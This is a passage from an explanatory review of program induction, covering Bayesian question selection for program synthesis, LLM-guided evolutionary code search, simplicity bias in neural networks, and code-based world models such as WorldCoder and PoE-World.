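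Suppose program A has a probability of 1/1,000 under the original prompt and 1/10 under the new one, while program B has 1/500 and 1/50. A now appears five times as often as B, but dividing each program's original probability by its new one gives A a weight of 1/100 and B a weight of 1/10. After weighting, A counts for half as much as B, as it did under the original prompt. This technique is called importance sampling.

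### A limit on the number of questions

Chan and Cotterell prove that the number of questions T is limited by the prior. Let p be the prior probability of the target's class, meaning the class that contains the hidden function, and suppose that p is at most 1/2. Let γ be the number of bits that every answer is guaranteed to carry. Then

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

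Suppose p is 2^−11, or 1/2,048, and every answer carries at least 1 bit, so no possible answer ever has a probability above 1/2. Each answer rules out the classes that disagree with it, and Bayes' rule divides the probabilities of the remaining classes by the probability of that answer. The target's class is never ruled out, so its probability at least doubles each time and is at least 1/2 after 10 answers. The algorithm stops only when a class has a probability above 1/2, so it may need an 11th question. The formula gives the same result, since log₂(1/(2 × 2^−11)) is 10.

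Chan and Cotterell's method compares well with testing on random inputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests, so the user would have to supply roughly 300 outputs to be fairly sure of catching it. The method needs a similar number of test inputs for the same accuracy, but the user only has to answer the questions the algorithm picks.

The limit on T ensures only that the algorithm stops. It returns a program from the wrong class if and only if some class with a higher prior probability than the target's fits every answer. As with single programs, the answers never change the ranking of the classes that fit them. If a wrong class starts with a probability of 2^−5 and fits every answer, it remains 64 times as probable as a target that started with 2^−11.

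The algorithm can even choose a wrong class before asking its first question. If the model in the toy example had given reversing a probability of 0.6, a user who wanted to sort in descending order would have received the reversing program. But if no class has a higher prior probability than the target's, the algorithm returns a program from the target's class.

These results hold for exact probabilities, but the algorithm can only estimate them from its samples. If no sampled program belongs to the target's class, the algorithm cannot find the target, whatever questions it asks.

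### Fewer questions, but the same blind spots

Chan and Cotterell tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CodeARC without function names. They compared their method with the original CodeARC agent, in which the same language model chooses the queries and when to stop. Unlike their method, the agent could also have its program checked twice along the way.

| Model | Starting examples | Accuracy: agent | Accuracy: Bayesian method | Examples seen: agent | Examples seen: Bayesian method |
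|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 10 | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 1 | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The largest accuracy gain with the Bayesian method was 22 percentage points, for Olmo3-7B, and the largest reduction in the number of examples was 10.5, for Qwen2.5-7B. Ministral-8B was less accurate with the Bayesian method, whether it started with one example or ten.

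In further experiments, asking questions clearly improved accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B started with one example, the full method was right 34% of the time, compared with 22% for sampling 112 programs and returning one from the largest class without asking anything. Choosing the best question mattered less, since random questions gave similar accuracy and used only about one more example per problem. Replacing the importance weights with equal weights also increased the number of examples needed, but made no significant difference to accuracy. The Bayesian calculations therefore mainly save the user effort, while accuracy depends mostly on the programs that the language model writes.

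The failures point the same way. With one starting example, the method had two main ways of going wrong:

- In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the sampled programs fitted all the answers.
- In 34% to 63% of runs, the algorithm settled on a wrong program.

It ran out of questions in at most about 1% of runs. Sampling more programs improved accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs, the largest number tested.

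The wrong programs are largely due to a miscalibrated prior. A prior is well calibrated if the classes it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. For all six models, the most probable class at the start was right far less often than its probability implied. The algorithm therefore often stopped too early, and when it returned a program, it had used fewer than three examples on average. Chan and Cotterell point out that CodeARC's hidden functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated for real users.

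A stronger model could help with both problems, and Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, was the most accurate. However, the importance weights require the probability of each token, which companies that sell access to their models may not reveal. Using equal weights avoids this requirement but takes more questions. The method also needs more computation than the agent, with 32 to 78 calls to the language model per problem instead of 5 to 10.

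### Searching for a higher score

In program induction, examples are evidence about a hidden rule. Other problems have no hidden rule, and the goal is to find the program with the highest score, such as one that packs circles as tightly as possible. Either of two packing programs with the same score will do, whereas only one of two programs that fit the same examples may be right. The search methods overlap, though, and a score that combined program length and errors, as MaxSynth's does, would turn a search for the highest-scoring program into program induction.

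Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied an evolutionary algorithm to such problems, repeatedly using a language model to change candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. One of its results concerned cap sets, sets of points with no three in a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that only 4 of 140 runs found this result. Such a low success rate is acceptable when anyone can check and score the answer, because one success is enough. A FlashFill user has no such score to tell the right program from the many others that fit the examples.

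Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also combines language models with automatic evaluation. *RadonBench* (2026), which applies an open-source version called OpenEvolve to geometry problems, describes the main steps:

1. The language model proposes exact edits to a block of Python code.
2. An evaluator that the model can't change runs the edited program and scores the result.
3. An archive keeps programs that score well, along with programs that behave differently from the rest, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

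Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a famous problem about matrix multiplication in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps for large n, and mathematicians want to know how small ω can be. The usual school method gives an exponent of 3. The best existing technique turns the question into a numerical optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves an upper bound on ω, and solutions with better scores prove tighter bounds.

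Dupont and colleagues first wrote an optimiser based on gradient descent that could handle about 7 million parameters, up from 25,000. It lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimiser's code, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162 and the bound to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve's changes account for about 40% of the reduction, using a mathematical technique supplied by human researchers.

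OpenAI soon overtook this result by proving that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches the same bound. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a preprint arguing that ω is exactly 9/4. A computer has checked only part of that proof, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 750 times the size of Dupont and colleagues' improvement. OpenAI's proof of the upper bound started from a different idea, based on multiplying polynomials. AlphaEvolve could not have found it in this setting, because the evaluator only scored solutions to the older technique's optimisation problem.

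A formal proof can also replace a numerical score as the test of a program. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) uses teams of AI agents and formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

Simpler searches can match or outperform evolution with an archive. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that calls a language model once per step and keeps no archive. For $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best packings found so far.

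*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared methods more systematically on 40 programming-contest problems. Each method used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could read and write a total of 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars. The methods had access to their scores on five public test cases, and separate hidden cases determined the final score.

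| Method | Programs tested per problem | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Write new programs, never revise them | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolve an archive (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |
| Revise one program at a time, with fresh starts | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, the study's own method | 41 | 1,542 |

ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 successor to AlphaEvolve, includes several archived programs in each prompt, which leaves fewer tokens for writing and testing new ones. It also improved less per program tested. Even with twice as many tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve, which revises its best program and restarts with a different algorithm when progress stops. But simply revising programs from several fresh starts did just as well as FlashEvolve, so FlashEvolve's extra rules had no clear benefit. Xu and colleagues used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve and a fairly small budget, so an archive might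 still help in much longer searches.

The language model also revised programs more successfully with detailed feedback. When it saw the result and error message for each test case, it fully repaired a partly failing program on the next attempt 52% of the time, compared with 36% without them.

The hidden test cases bring back some of the difficulty of program induction, because a program could do well on the public cases and badly on new ones. This was a minor problem here, since revising programs from fresh starts scored almost the same with five public cases (1,560) as with 50 (1,562).

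## Whether training a neural network is itself program induction

When a language model writes a Python function, the program ends up outside the network, where an interpreter can run it. A stronger claim of unity is that a trained network is already a program, so it does not need to write one out for its learning to count as program induction. On this view, training is a search through programs, and networks do well on new data because the search favours simple functions, much as Solomonoff's prior does.

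In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than other predictors do, and that gradient descent approximates it during training. If they are right, program induction describes much of modern machine learning, including networks that never write code.

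### What networks can compute

A trained network is trivially a program, since its weights and the code that runs them turn inputs into outputs, but a lookup table is a program in the same sense. The claim that training is program induction is more interesting if networks can express a wide range of programs, and in theory they can. In 1992 Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. A common construction stores the machine's memory in the digits of a neuron's value, which requires unlimited precision, so real networks can simulate only machines with limited memory.

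Being able to express a program is also different from learning it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) notes that the well-known theorems showing that networks can approximate any function hold equally for histograms. Young and Witbrock cite experiments in which trained Transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, but worse on more demanding ones. They therefore consider a weaker hypothesis, that a Transformer resembles a mixture of machines simpler than Turing machines.

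### Why a learner needs a preference

A function that takes seven bits and returns one bit has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. If a learner has seen the right outputs for 64 inputs, 2^64 functions still fit, or about 2 × 10^19. Exactly half of these return 1 for any given unseen input, so a learner that treats all functions alike can only guess.

No-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs, so one that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this hardly matters in practice, because real-world problems share a lot of structure and the biases of neural networks suit it.

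Ebtekar and colleagues agree about the structure but don't think past success can justify relying on it, because predicting what the next problem will be like is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. That is a fair objection to justifying induction. But explaining why networks have worked so far requires only that they have a certain bias and that the data match it, and researchers can check both.

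### Measuring the prior of a network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias on these seven-bit functions. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The random weights define a prior over functions, just as a random program generator defines a prior over programs, and how often a function appears is an estimate of its prior probability. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and estimated the string's complexity, K, with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low values to strings with many repeated parts.

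The probability that random weights produced a particular function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and random weights were about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

With a somewhat weaker bias toward simplicity, complex functions would have most of the total probability. There are about 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20, so the two groups have the same total probability if each complex function is 2^80 times less probable than each simple one. If probability instead falls as 2^(−K/2), each simple function is still 2^40 times as probable as each complex one, but the complex group is about a trillion times as probable as the simple group.

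Mingard and colleagues could test this because, in the type of network they used, larger random weights weaken the bias. With weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but most random weights produced complex functions. They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made mistakes on them. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias did much worse on the other 64 inputs. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly.

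Larger weights might also affect training in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the prior caused the difference. But Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule, with some approximations, to combine the measured prior with the likelihood of the training data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent learned. For these small networks, training behaves approximately like Bayesian inference with a preference for simple functions.

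The evidence from larger problems is less direct because they were too big for the full Bayesian calculation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image datasets, networks with larger starting weights also generalised worse. Mingard and colleagues say their theory addresses why large networks generalise at all, and that recent progress in language models probably depends on further biases that arise during training.

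A preference for simplicity can also cause mistakes. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), this preference helps networks perform well on data like their training data but is the root cause of failures on other data, because it leads them to rely on shortcuts. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, checking for a green background may be a simpler rule than any based on the cow itself.

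### Small circuits and short programs

A bias towards low Lempel–Ziv complexity isn't quite a bias towards short programs. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but their Lempel–Ziv complexity is high because they contain few long repeats. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, so the finding doesn't depend on using Lempel–Ziv, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the bias is towards short programs in particular.

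Several mathematical results link neural networks to simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that random weights in a wide network are disproportionately likely to give functions that a much narrower network could compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reports that choosing the smallest weights that fit the data acts as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. But it isn't clear that ordinary training finds the smallest weights. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this doubt about a similar result relating weight size to circuit size.

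A narrow network without loops resembles a small circuit rather than a short program. A program can add numbers of any length with a single loop, while a circuit needs more parts for each extra digit. A preference for small circuits therefore favours simple rules for inputs of a fixed size, but not necessarily rules that work at every size. Recurrence and external memory would remove this limit, and writing out intermediate steps eases it for Transformers. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs.

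### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach networks Solomonoff's method directly. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Each network trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

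To predict such data as well as possible, a network has to weigh all the programs that could have produced the symbols so far. If program lengths, running times and data were unlimited, the best predictions would be Solomonoff's. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

Larger networks predicted better, and their losses were lower than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. That is impressive because the bound was calculated from the program that generated each sequence, and the networks never saw those programs. But the bound counts only that one program, while the ideal predictor sums over all the programs that fit the sequence, so a network's loss can be below the bound and still be far above the ideal predictor's.

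A more precise test used simpler random sources, for which the optimal Bayesian predictor is computable. After training on these, the largest Transformer matched the optimal predictor. But Transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs did better. Young and Witbrock suggest that this may be due to how the Transformer numbered positions in the sequence, since its training included no number above 256.

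Training on random programs also transferred to 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but it improved the Transformers' accuracy only slightly. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that random programs may give little weight to the tasks people care about, whereas people wrote the text that language models learn from. Ebtekar and colleagues add that such training can't fully explain success on new sequences, because many functions fit all the training data but differ elsewhere, so the network must already have a suitable bias.

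### Language models as compressors

Another argument for the strong claim starts from compression. Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor that uses about −log₂ q bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability q. Language models are trained to minimise this quantity, so learning to predict text is also learning to compress it.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how general this ability is. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A language model can therefore pick up regularities in kinds of data it was hardly trained on.

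These figures leave out the size of the model, which a description length should include. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the weights take up 14 gigabytes, so the total is 1,409% of the original size. LZMA2, the compression method used by 7-Zip, reached 23.0% with almost no overhead. At these rates, Llama 2 would give a smaller total than LZMA2 only on more than about 100 gigabytes of text.

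A much smaller Transformer, with 3.2 million weights, was trained on the first tenth of the same gigabyte of Wikipedia and compressed the whole gigabyte to 17.7% of its original size, counting the weights. The weights and compressed text together were therefore a short description of that gigabyte. But the Transformer more than doubled the size of the images, so it lacked Chinchilla's generality.

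The sender can avoid sending the weights if both sender and receiver run the same training script and update identical networks as each piece of data arrives. The message then contains only the script and the compressed data. Delétang and colleagues note that large networks compress better by this measure, though they didn't use it because it requires too much computation. The script may be short even when the trained weights take many bits to describe. A defender of the strong claim could therefore say that the simple program is the learning procedure, but that is different from claiming that training finds a simple program.

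The fact that a network compresses data also isn't evidence that it searches through programs, though how well it compresses is informative. Any predictor can be used to compress data, and Delétang and colleagues even do the reverse, turning gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a predictor.

### An approximation of what?

Sterkenburg's objection to the "gold standard" applies here too. If every computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of machine, then calling a network such an approximation can't explain why it generalises and another network does not.

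Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues' results. It is interesting, and possibly significant, that certain networks have a prior that resembles a common compression method and suits real-world data. But calling this prior a stand-in for "the" universal prior adds nothing.

The best reply is that the measured bias towards simple functions can be described without calling training program induction. Both of Mingard and colleagues' networks count as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor in this loose sense, but only one had a bias strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, and the two generalised differently as a result. The experiment could have turned out otherwise, so it is a finding about networks. It supports a claim about a particular complexity measure and certain kinds of network, which is narrower than the claim that program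 induction unifies symbolic, neural and Bayesian learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to rescue the wider claim by changing what "simple" means. They give the universal machine access to q, which stands for all the information the learner already has, including any programming languages and software it can reach. A program is then simple if a short instruction can produce it from q. They prove that on any data x, and for any predictor p,

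loss of the mixture − loss of p ≤ I + c

Here I is the number of bits of information about x that p's code contains and q does not, and c depends only on the reference machine. A predictor with next year's sports results written into it could outperform the mixture, but nobody can write that predictor today. A more suitable programming language gives no large advantage, because the mixture can use any language available to the learner.

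This solves the problem of choosing a machine better than calling some machines natural does, because it uses the learner's actual situation. But the mixture is still incomputable, and the theorem doesn't show that any network comes close to it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe as preliminary the evidence that modern systems resemble the mixture.

### Giving a network a prior made of programs

Researchers can also try to give a network a bias of their choice. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) started from a prior similar to Yang and Piantadosi's, which favours short programs for generating strings. In each of 25,000 rounds, they drew an artificial language from the prior, trained a copy of an LSTM on some of the language's strings, and adjusted the original's weights so that later copies would do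 better on unseen strings.

The resulting network could learn artificial languages from a few examples. It could also learn from ordinary English text, which is too complicated for the program learner, and it handled recursion better than a standard network.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not acquire a prior. The method gives it good starting weights, but nothing in its later training penalises complicated solutions. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. A Bayesian learner wouldn't normally get worse with more computing time, but when Well and colleagues continued to about 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 test languages, most clearly on those with many possible strings.

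They also tested whether the network could count well enough to end strings of aⁿbⁿ in the right place.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 most frequent strings | Largest n with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The network saw only strings with n up to 4 in training but got the ending right for n as large as 51, so it had done much more than memorise. But training on 10,000 times as many strings didn't extend its range, whereas the program that Yang and Piantadosi's system found works for every n. The original score didn't reflect this difference because it covered only the most frequent strings, which are short.

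Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, transferred conclusions from programs instead. They used a language model to generate nearly 15,000 situations, such as a tournament with a few known results, and to write a probabilistic program for each. Running the program gave a posterior distribution for questions such as how strong a player is. They then trained small open models to answer with the same distributions.

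On new sports scenarios, the fit between a model's answers and people's average judgments (R²) rose from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for the probabilistic programs themselves (0.77). The training also helped on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the gap between one model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 to 11 percentage points on average. When the targets were only the average answers instead of the full distributions, the gap fell only to 22 points. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.0% to 61.2%. The method depends on the language model writing suitable programs, and Zhang and colleagues checked only some of the programs.

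### Behaving like a program and holding one

All these results concern how networks behave. A network behaves like a simple program if its outputs match the program's on the inputs tested. In a stronger sense, it contains the program if its weights and internal states encode the program's steps and variables in a form that someone could read out and run separately. For aⁿbⁿ, the program might be a counter that goes up with each a and down with each b. An LSTM can represent such a counter exactly, but the network that Well and colleagues tested predicted the end of the string increasingly early as n grew. It seems to have learned to approximate counting well over a limited range.

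Behaviour on a finite set of inputs can't show whether a network applies a general rule or has in effect stored a table. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as computing the same function if they agree on all 128 inputs, so their prior describes which outputs are likely and not how the network produces them. Similarly, the models that Zhang and colleagues trained perform a form of amortised inference, giving answers close to those of a probabilistic program without writing or running one.

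Young and Witbrock suspect that networks contain programs. They cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large random network contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, can perform about as well as the whole network. They infer that training may select from many programs already present at the start. But a subnetwork that trains well is not yet a working program. They leave finding such subnetworks and converting them into ordinary code to future research.

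## The case for programs as a representation of knowledge

Converting a trained network into ordinary code is worthwhile only if code is a better form for knowledge than weights. Ellis argues in the thesis that machine learning needs a representation of knowledge with at least four properties: it should express a wide range of ideas, be interpretable by people, be reusable by both people and machines, and let a learner generalise from few examples. The thesis argues that programs can contribute to all four, though it doesn't claim they are the only answer.

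Programs with any one of these properties are easy to find, but one with all four is harder to find because a program that describes a complicated world may be too long to read or to learn from a few examples.

### What a language can express

A learner that writes Python can in principle express any computable rule. Earlier systems that learned the rules of games from gameplay used restricted languages. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) note in *PoE-World* that these systems did well on benchmarks designed together with their languages. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) doubt in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* that such methods will apply generally until they support a general-purpose language.

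But recurrent networks can also simulate any Turing machine in theory, so universality isn't a reason to prefer programs. Universality also doesn't help a learner find the right program, as the long running time of Levin search shows.

A better argument is that one short loop can replace a circuit that grows with the size of its input. Chaudhuri and colleagues also point out that programs can sometimes naturally represent long, step-by-step tasks that are difficult for deep networks. This advantage depends on the kind of knowledge, however, since nobody knows a short procedure for tasks such as recognising a friend's voice.

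### Reading what a machine has written

People can read a program line by line, test each part and correct it, which they can't do with millions of weights. But code written by a machine can be hard to follow. PoE-World and WorldCoder, two systems described below, both wrote programs to simulate the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines, but it predicted that the player could fly around the map and fire bullets, which don't exist in the game. PoE-World's was much more accurate but had more than 4,000 lines. Each of its rules is simple, but to understand a prediction, a reader also has to work out how the rules combine.

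Good names make code easier to read, but a library learner may store a function under an arbitrary label instead of a name like `down` in the earlier example. LILO therefore uses a language model to write names and descriptions for the functions it learns. Names can also help models, as they did on CodeARC. But a generated name is a guess about what a function does, and a wrong one could mislead both people and models.

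Another argument for programs is that those with a simple structure are easier to verify formally than deep networks. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that analysing even simple properties of deep networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Arbitrary programs are harder still in the worst case, because Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that works for all of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe specialised models that combine neural and symbolic parts, in which analysing the safety of the whole model reduces to analysing the simpler symbolic parts.

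### Extracting programs from networks

Extracting a program from a trained network could combine the network's ease of training with the program's readability. In the early 1990s, researchers extracted logical rules and finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of states) from networks. Others turned hand-written rules into networks, which they then refined with data. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these rule-based networks needed less data and tended to generalise better than ordinary ones, but this early work had limited practical impact.

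*Opening the AI black box* (2024) introduces MIPS, a fully automated method that turns simple algorithms learned by networks into Python, and calls it a modest first step. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead designed a restricted Transformer that they could train by gradient descent and then automatically convert into a readable program. It performed about as well as standard Transformers of similar size on a range of small problems, and they could look for its mistakes with ordinary code-analysis tools. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs from a specially designed network, the Discrete Transformer.

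It is difficult to tell whether an extracted program is the one the network uses, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by compiling known programs, including ones for sorting and checking parentheses, into the weights of a Transformer. Researchers can then test whether an extraction method recovers the original program.

RASP is a programming language that a compiler can translate into Transformer weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does the reverse, extracting RASP programs from Transformers trained in the ordinary way. It finds that Transformers trained on a single artificial task often implement simple, readable programs if they generalise to inputs longer than those in training. This is the most direct evidence so far that some networks contain programs in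 the stronger sense, rather than just behaving like programs. It is still an open question whether language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain such programs.

### Reusing a part

A function has defined inputs and outputs, so another program can call it without depending on how it works inside. If someone corrects the function, every program that calls it benefits. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that functions in ordinary code must satisfy certain requirements at their interfaces, while the layers of a network need not. Engineers reuse layers by freezing their weights and training new layers for another task, but they usually have to take whole layers because they can't tell which weights produce which ability.

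Tang and colleagues tested reuse with a series of small grid games. In the first, the agent had to reach a green square. The second added keys and doors, so the agent had to explore a little more and extend its code. The third added only a new instruction, "open the door". The agent kept its code for how the world works, wrote a new reward function for the instruction, and succeeded without further exploration. A neural system can also keep its model of the world separate from its goals, but it would be hard to take out only the part about doors.

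Code doesn't guarantee reuse, as the studies of LEGO-Prover and TroVE showed, and dividing it into neat parts can make its predictions worse. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) gave a language model the same evidence about one game and required it to organise its code in different ways. The code predicted unseen events worst when each type of object had to have its own rules. Many effects in the game involved several objects, so they didn't belong to any single type, and wrong divisions made early were hard to repair. The most accurate programs stored facts about each object separately but put the rules for interactions in shared code.

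### One rule in two languages

A learner that searches for programs can generalise from a few examples only if its programming language suits the rule. Suppose it sees strings of ten binary digits and must answer yes whenever the number of 1s is odd. One language has 16 symbols, each taking 4 bits, including `sum`, `mod` (the remainder after division) and the number `2`. In this language the rule is `(mod (sum x) 2)`, which takes 16 bits.

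The other language can only list combinations of digits for which the answer is yes, such as "the first digit is 1 and the second is 0". Changing any digit changes the answer, so each combination has to specify all ten. Half of the 1,024 possible strings have an odd number of 1s, so the rule needs 512 combinations, or 5,120 tests of single digits. There are 20 possible tests, and each takes about 4.3 bits, so the rule takes about 22,000 bits, compared with 1,024 for a table of all the answers.

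The earlier bound on total loss implies that a learner that mixes all programs in the first language gives the right answer a probability of one half or less at most 16 times. In the second language the limit is about 22,000 times, which is useless because there are only 1,024 strings.

The second language may be better for a different rule, such as "the third digit is 1 and the seventh is 0", which it can express with two tests, or about 9 bits. The first language can't express this rule unless some of its symbols can refer to individual digits.

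Whether a learner can succeed from a few examples therefore depends on both the language and the task. Someone has to choose a suitable language, or the learner has to acquire one from earlier tasks, as DreamCoder does, or from human-written code, as language models do.

### Writing a simulator of the world

Knowledge of an environment is a good test of all four properties, because an agent can use it for many different goals. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action. Neural world models store these predictions in weights and usually need a lot of experience. WorldCoder instead uses a language model to write the world model in Python:

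1. The agent takes some random actions and records what happened. It sees the world as a list of objects with names and positions.
2. The language model writes one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward.
3. The system runs this code on all the recorded events. If a prediction is wrong, the language model sees the mistake and revises the code.
4. The code must also be optimistic, meaning that it must predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward.
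5. A planner searches the code for such a sequence, and the agent carries it out. If something unexpected happens, the language model revises the code again.

Optimism guides exploration. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward. The code might include a reward for touching the key, so the agent goes to the key. Even if it gets no reward there, it has reached the key it needs and learned that touching it earns nothing.

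In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model of the game from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks by trial and error, took more than a million steps to learn the version with two boxes. The comparison is uneven, since the training data for GPT-4, which wrote WorldCoder's code, almost certainly included material about Sokoban. But that knowledge wasn't enough on its own, since an agent that used GPT-4 directly to choose each move solved only about 15% of the basic levels. In WorldCoder, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the language model builds a simulation instead of simulating the world itself. Building the model cost about $15, and the agent then needed no further calls to GPT-4 as it played.

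WorldCoder assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that actions always have the same effects. It also looks for one program that explains everything, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider intractable even for Atari games. Their PoE-World has a language model write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity, and combines their predictions:

P(next | history) ∝ ∏ Pᵢ(next | history)^θᵢ

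Here Pᵢ is program i's prediction for one property of an object, such as its speed, and θᵢ is the program's weight. A program that doesn't mention a property gives every value of that property the same probability, so it has no effect on the result.

Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall, and the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. A rule about the left button, with weight 1, gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A rule about walls, with weight 2, gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying the first set by the square of the second gives 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. After rescaling, the probability that the player stays still is 88%. Gradient descent fits the weights to the recorded events, and the system deletes programs whose weights are too low.

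PoE-World and WorldCoder both started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then played for at most 3,000 steps. The table compares them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't build a world model. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent collected the first key. The altered games rearrange familiar objects or add more of them.

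| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method to collect the key, even though the demonstration never showed how. But it lost at Pong, while PPO became very good with enough practice. The results also don't show that code alone made the difference. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that splitting knowledge into small parts is a separate choice from writing it as code, since programs can be monolithic and networks can have separate parts.

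*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with a neural world model, on tasks where the agent sees only part of the world. Its system, Pinductor, has a language model write a probabilistic simulator, including how the hidden parts change and what the agent should see. Pinductor then uses Bayes' rule to track which hidden states are likely. It scores each simulator by how well it predicts the observations, and the language model uses the errors to improve the code.

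With ten demonstrations and three practice episodes per task, Pinductor performed comparably to DreamerV3, a leading neural world model, after 1,000 episodes with the same demonstrations. Pinductor did better on two of the tasks and worse on two others. Its performance depended on testing and revising the simulator. In a game with lava, the agent won 83% of episodes with the full method, but only 8% when the language model wrote the simulator once without revising it.

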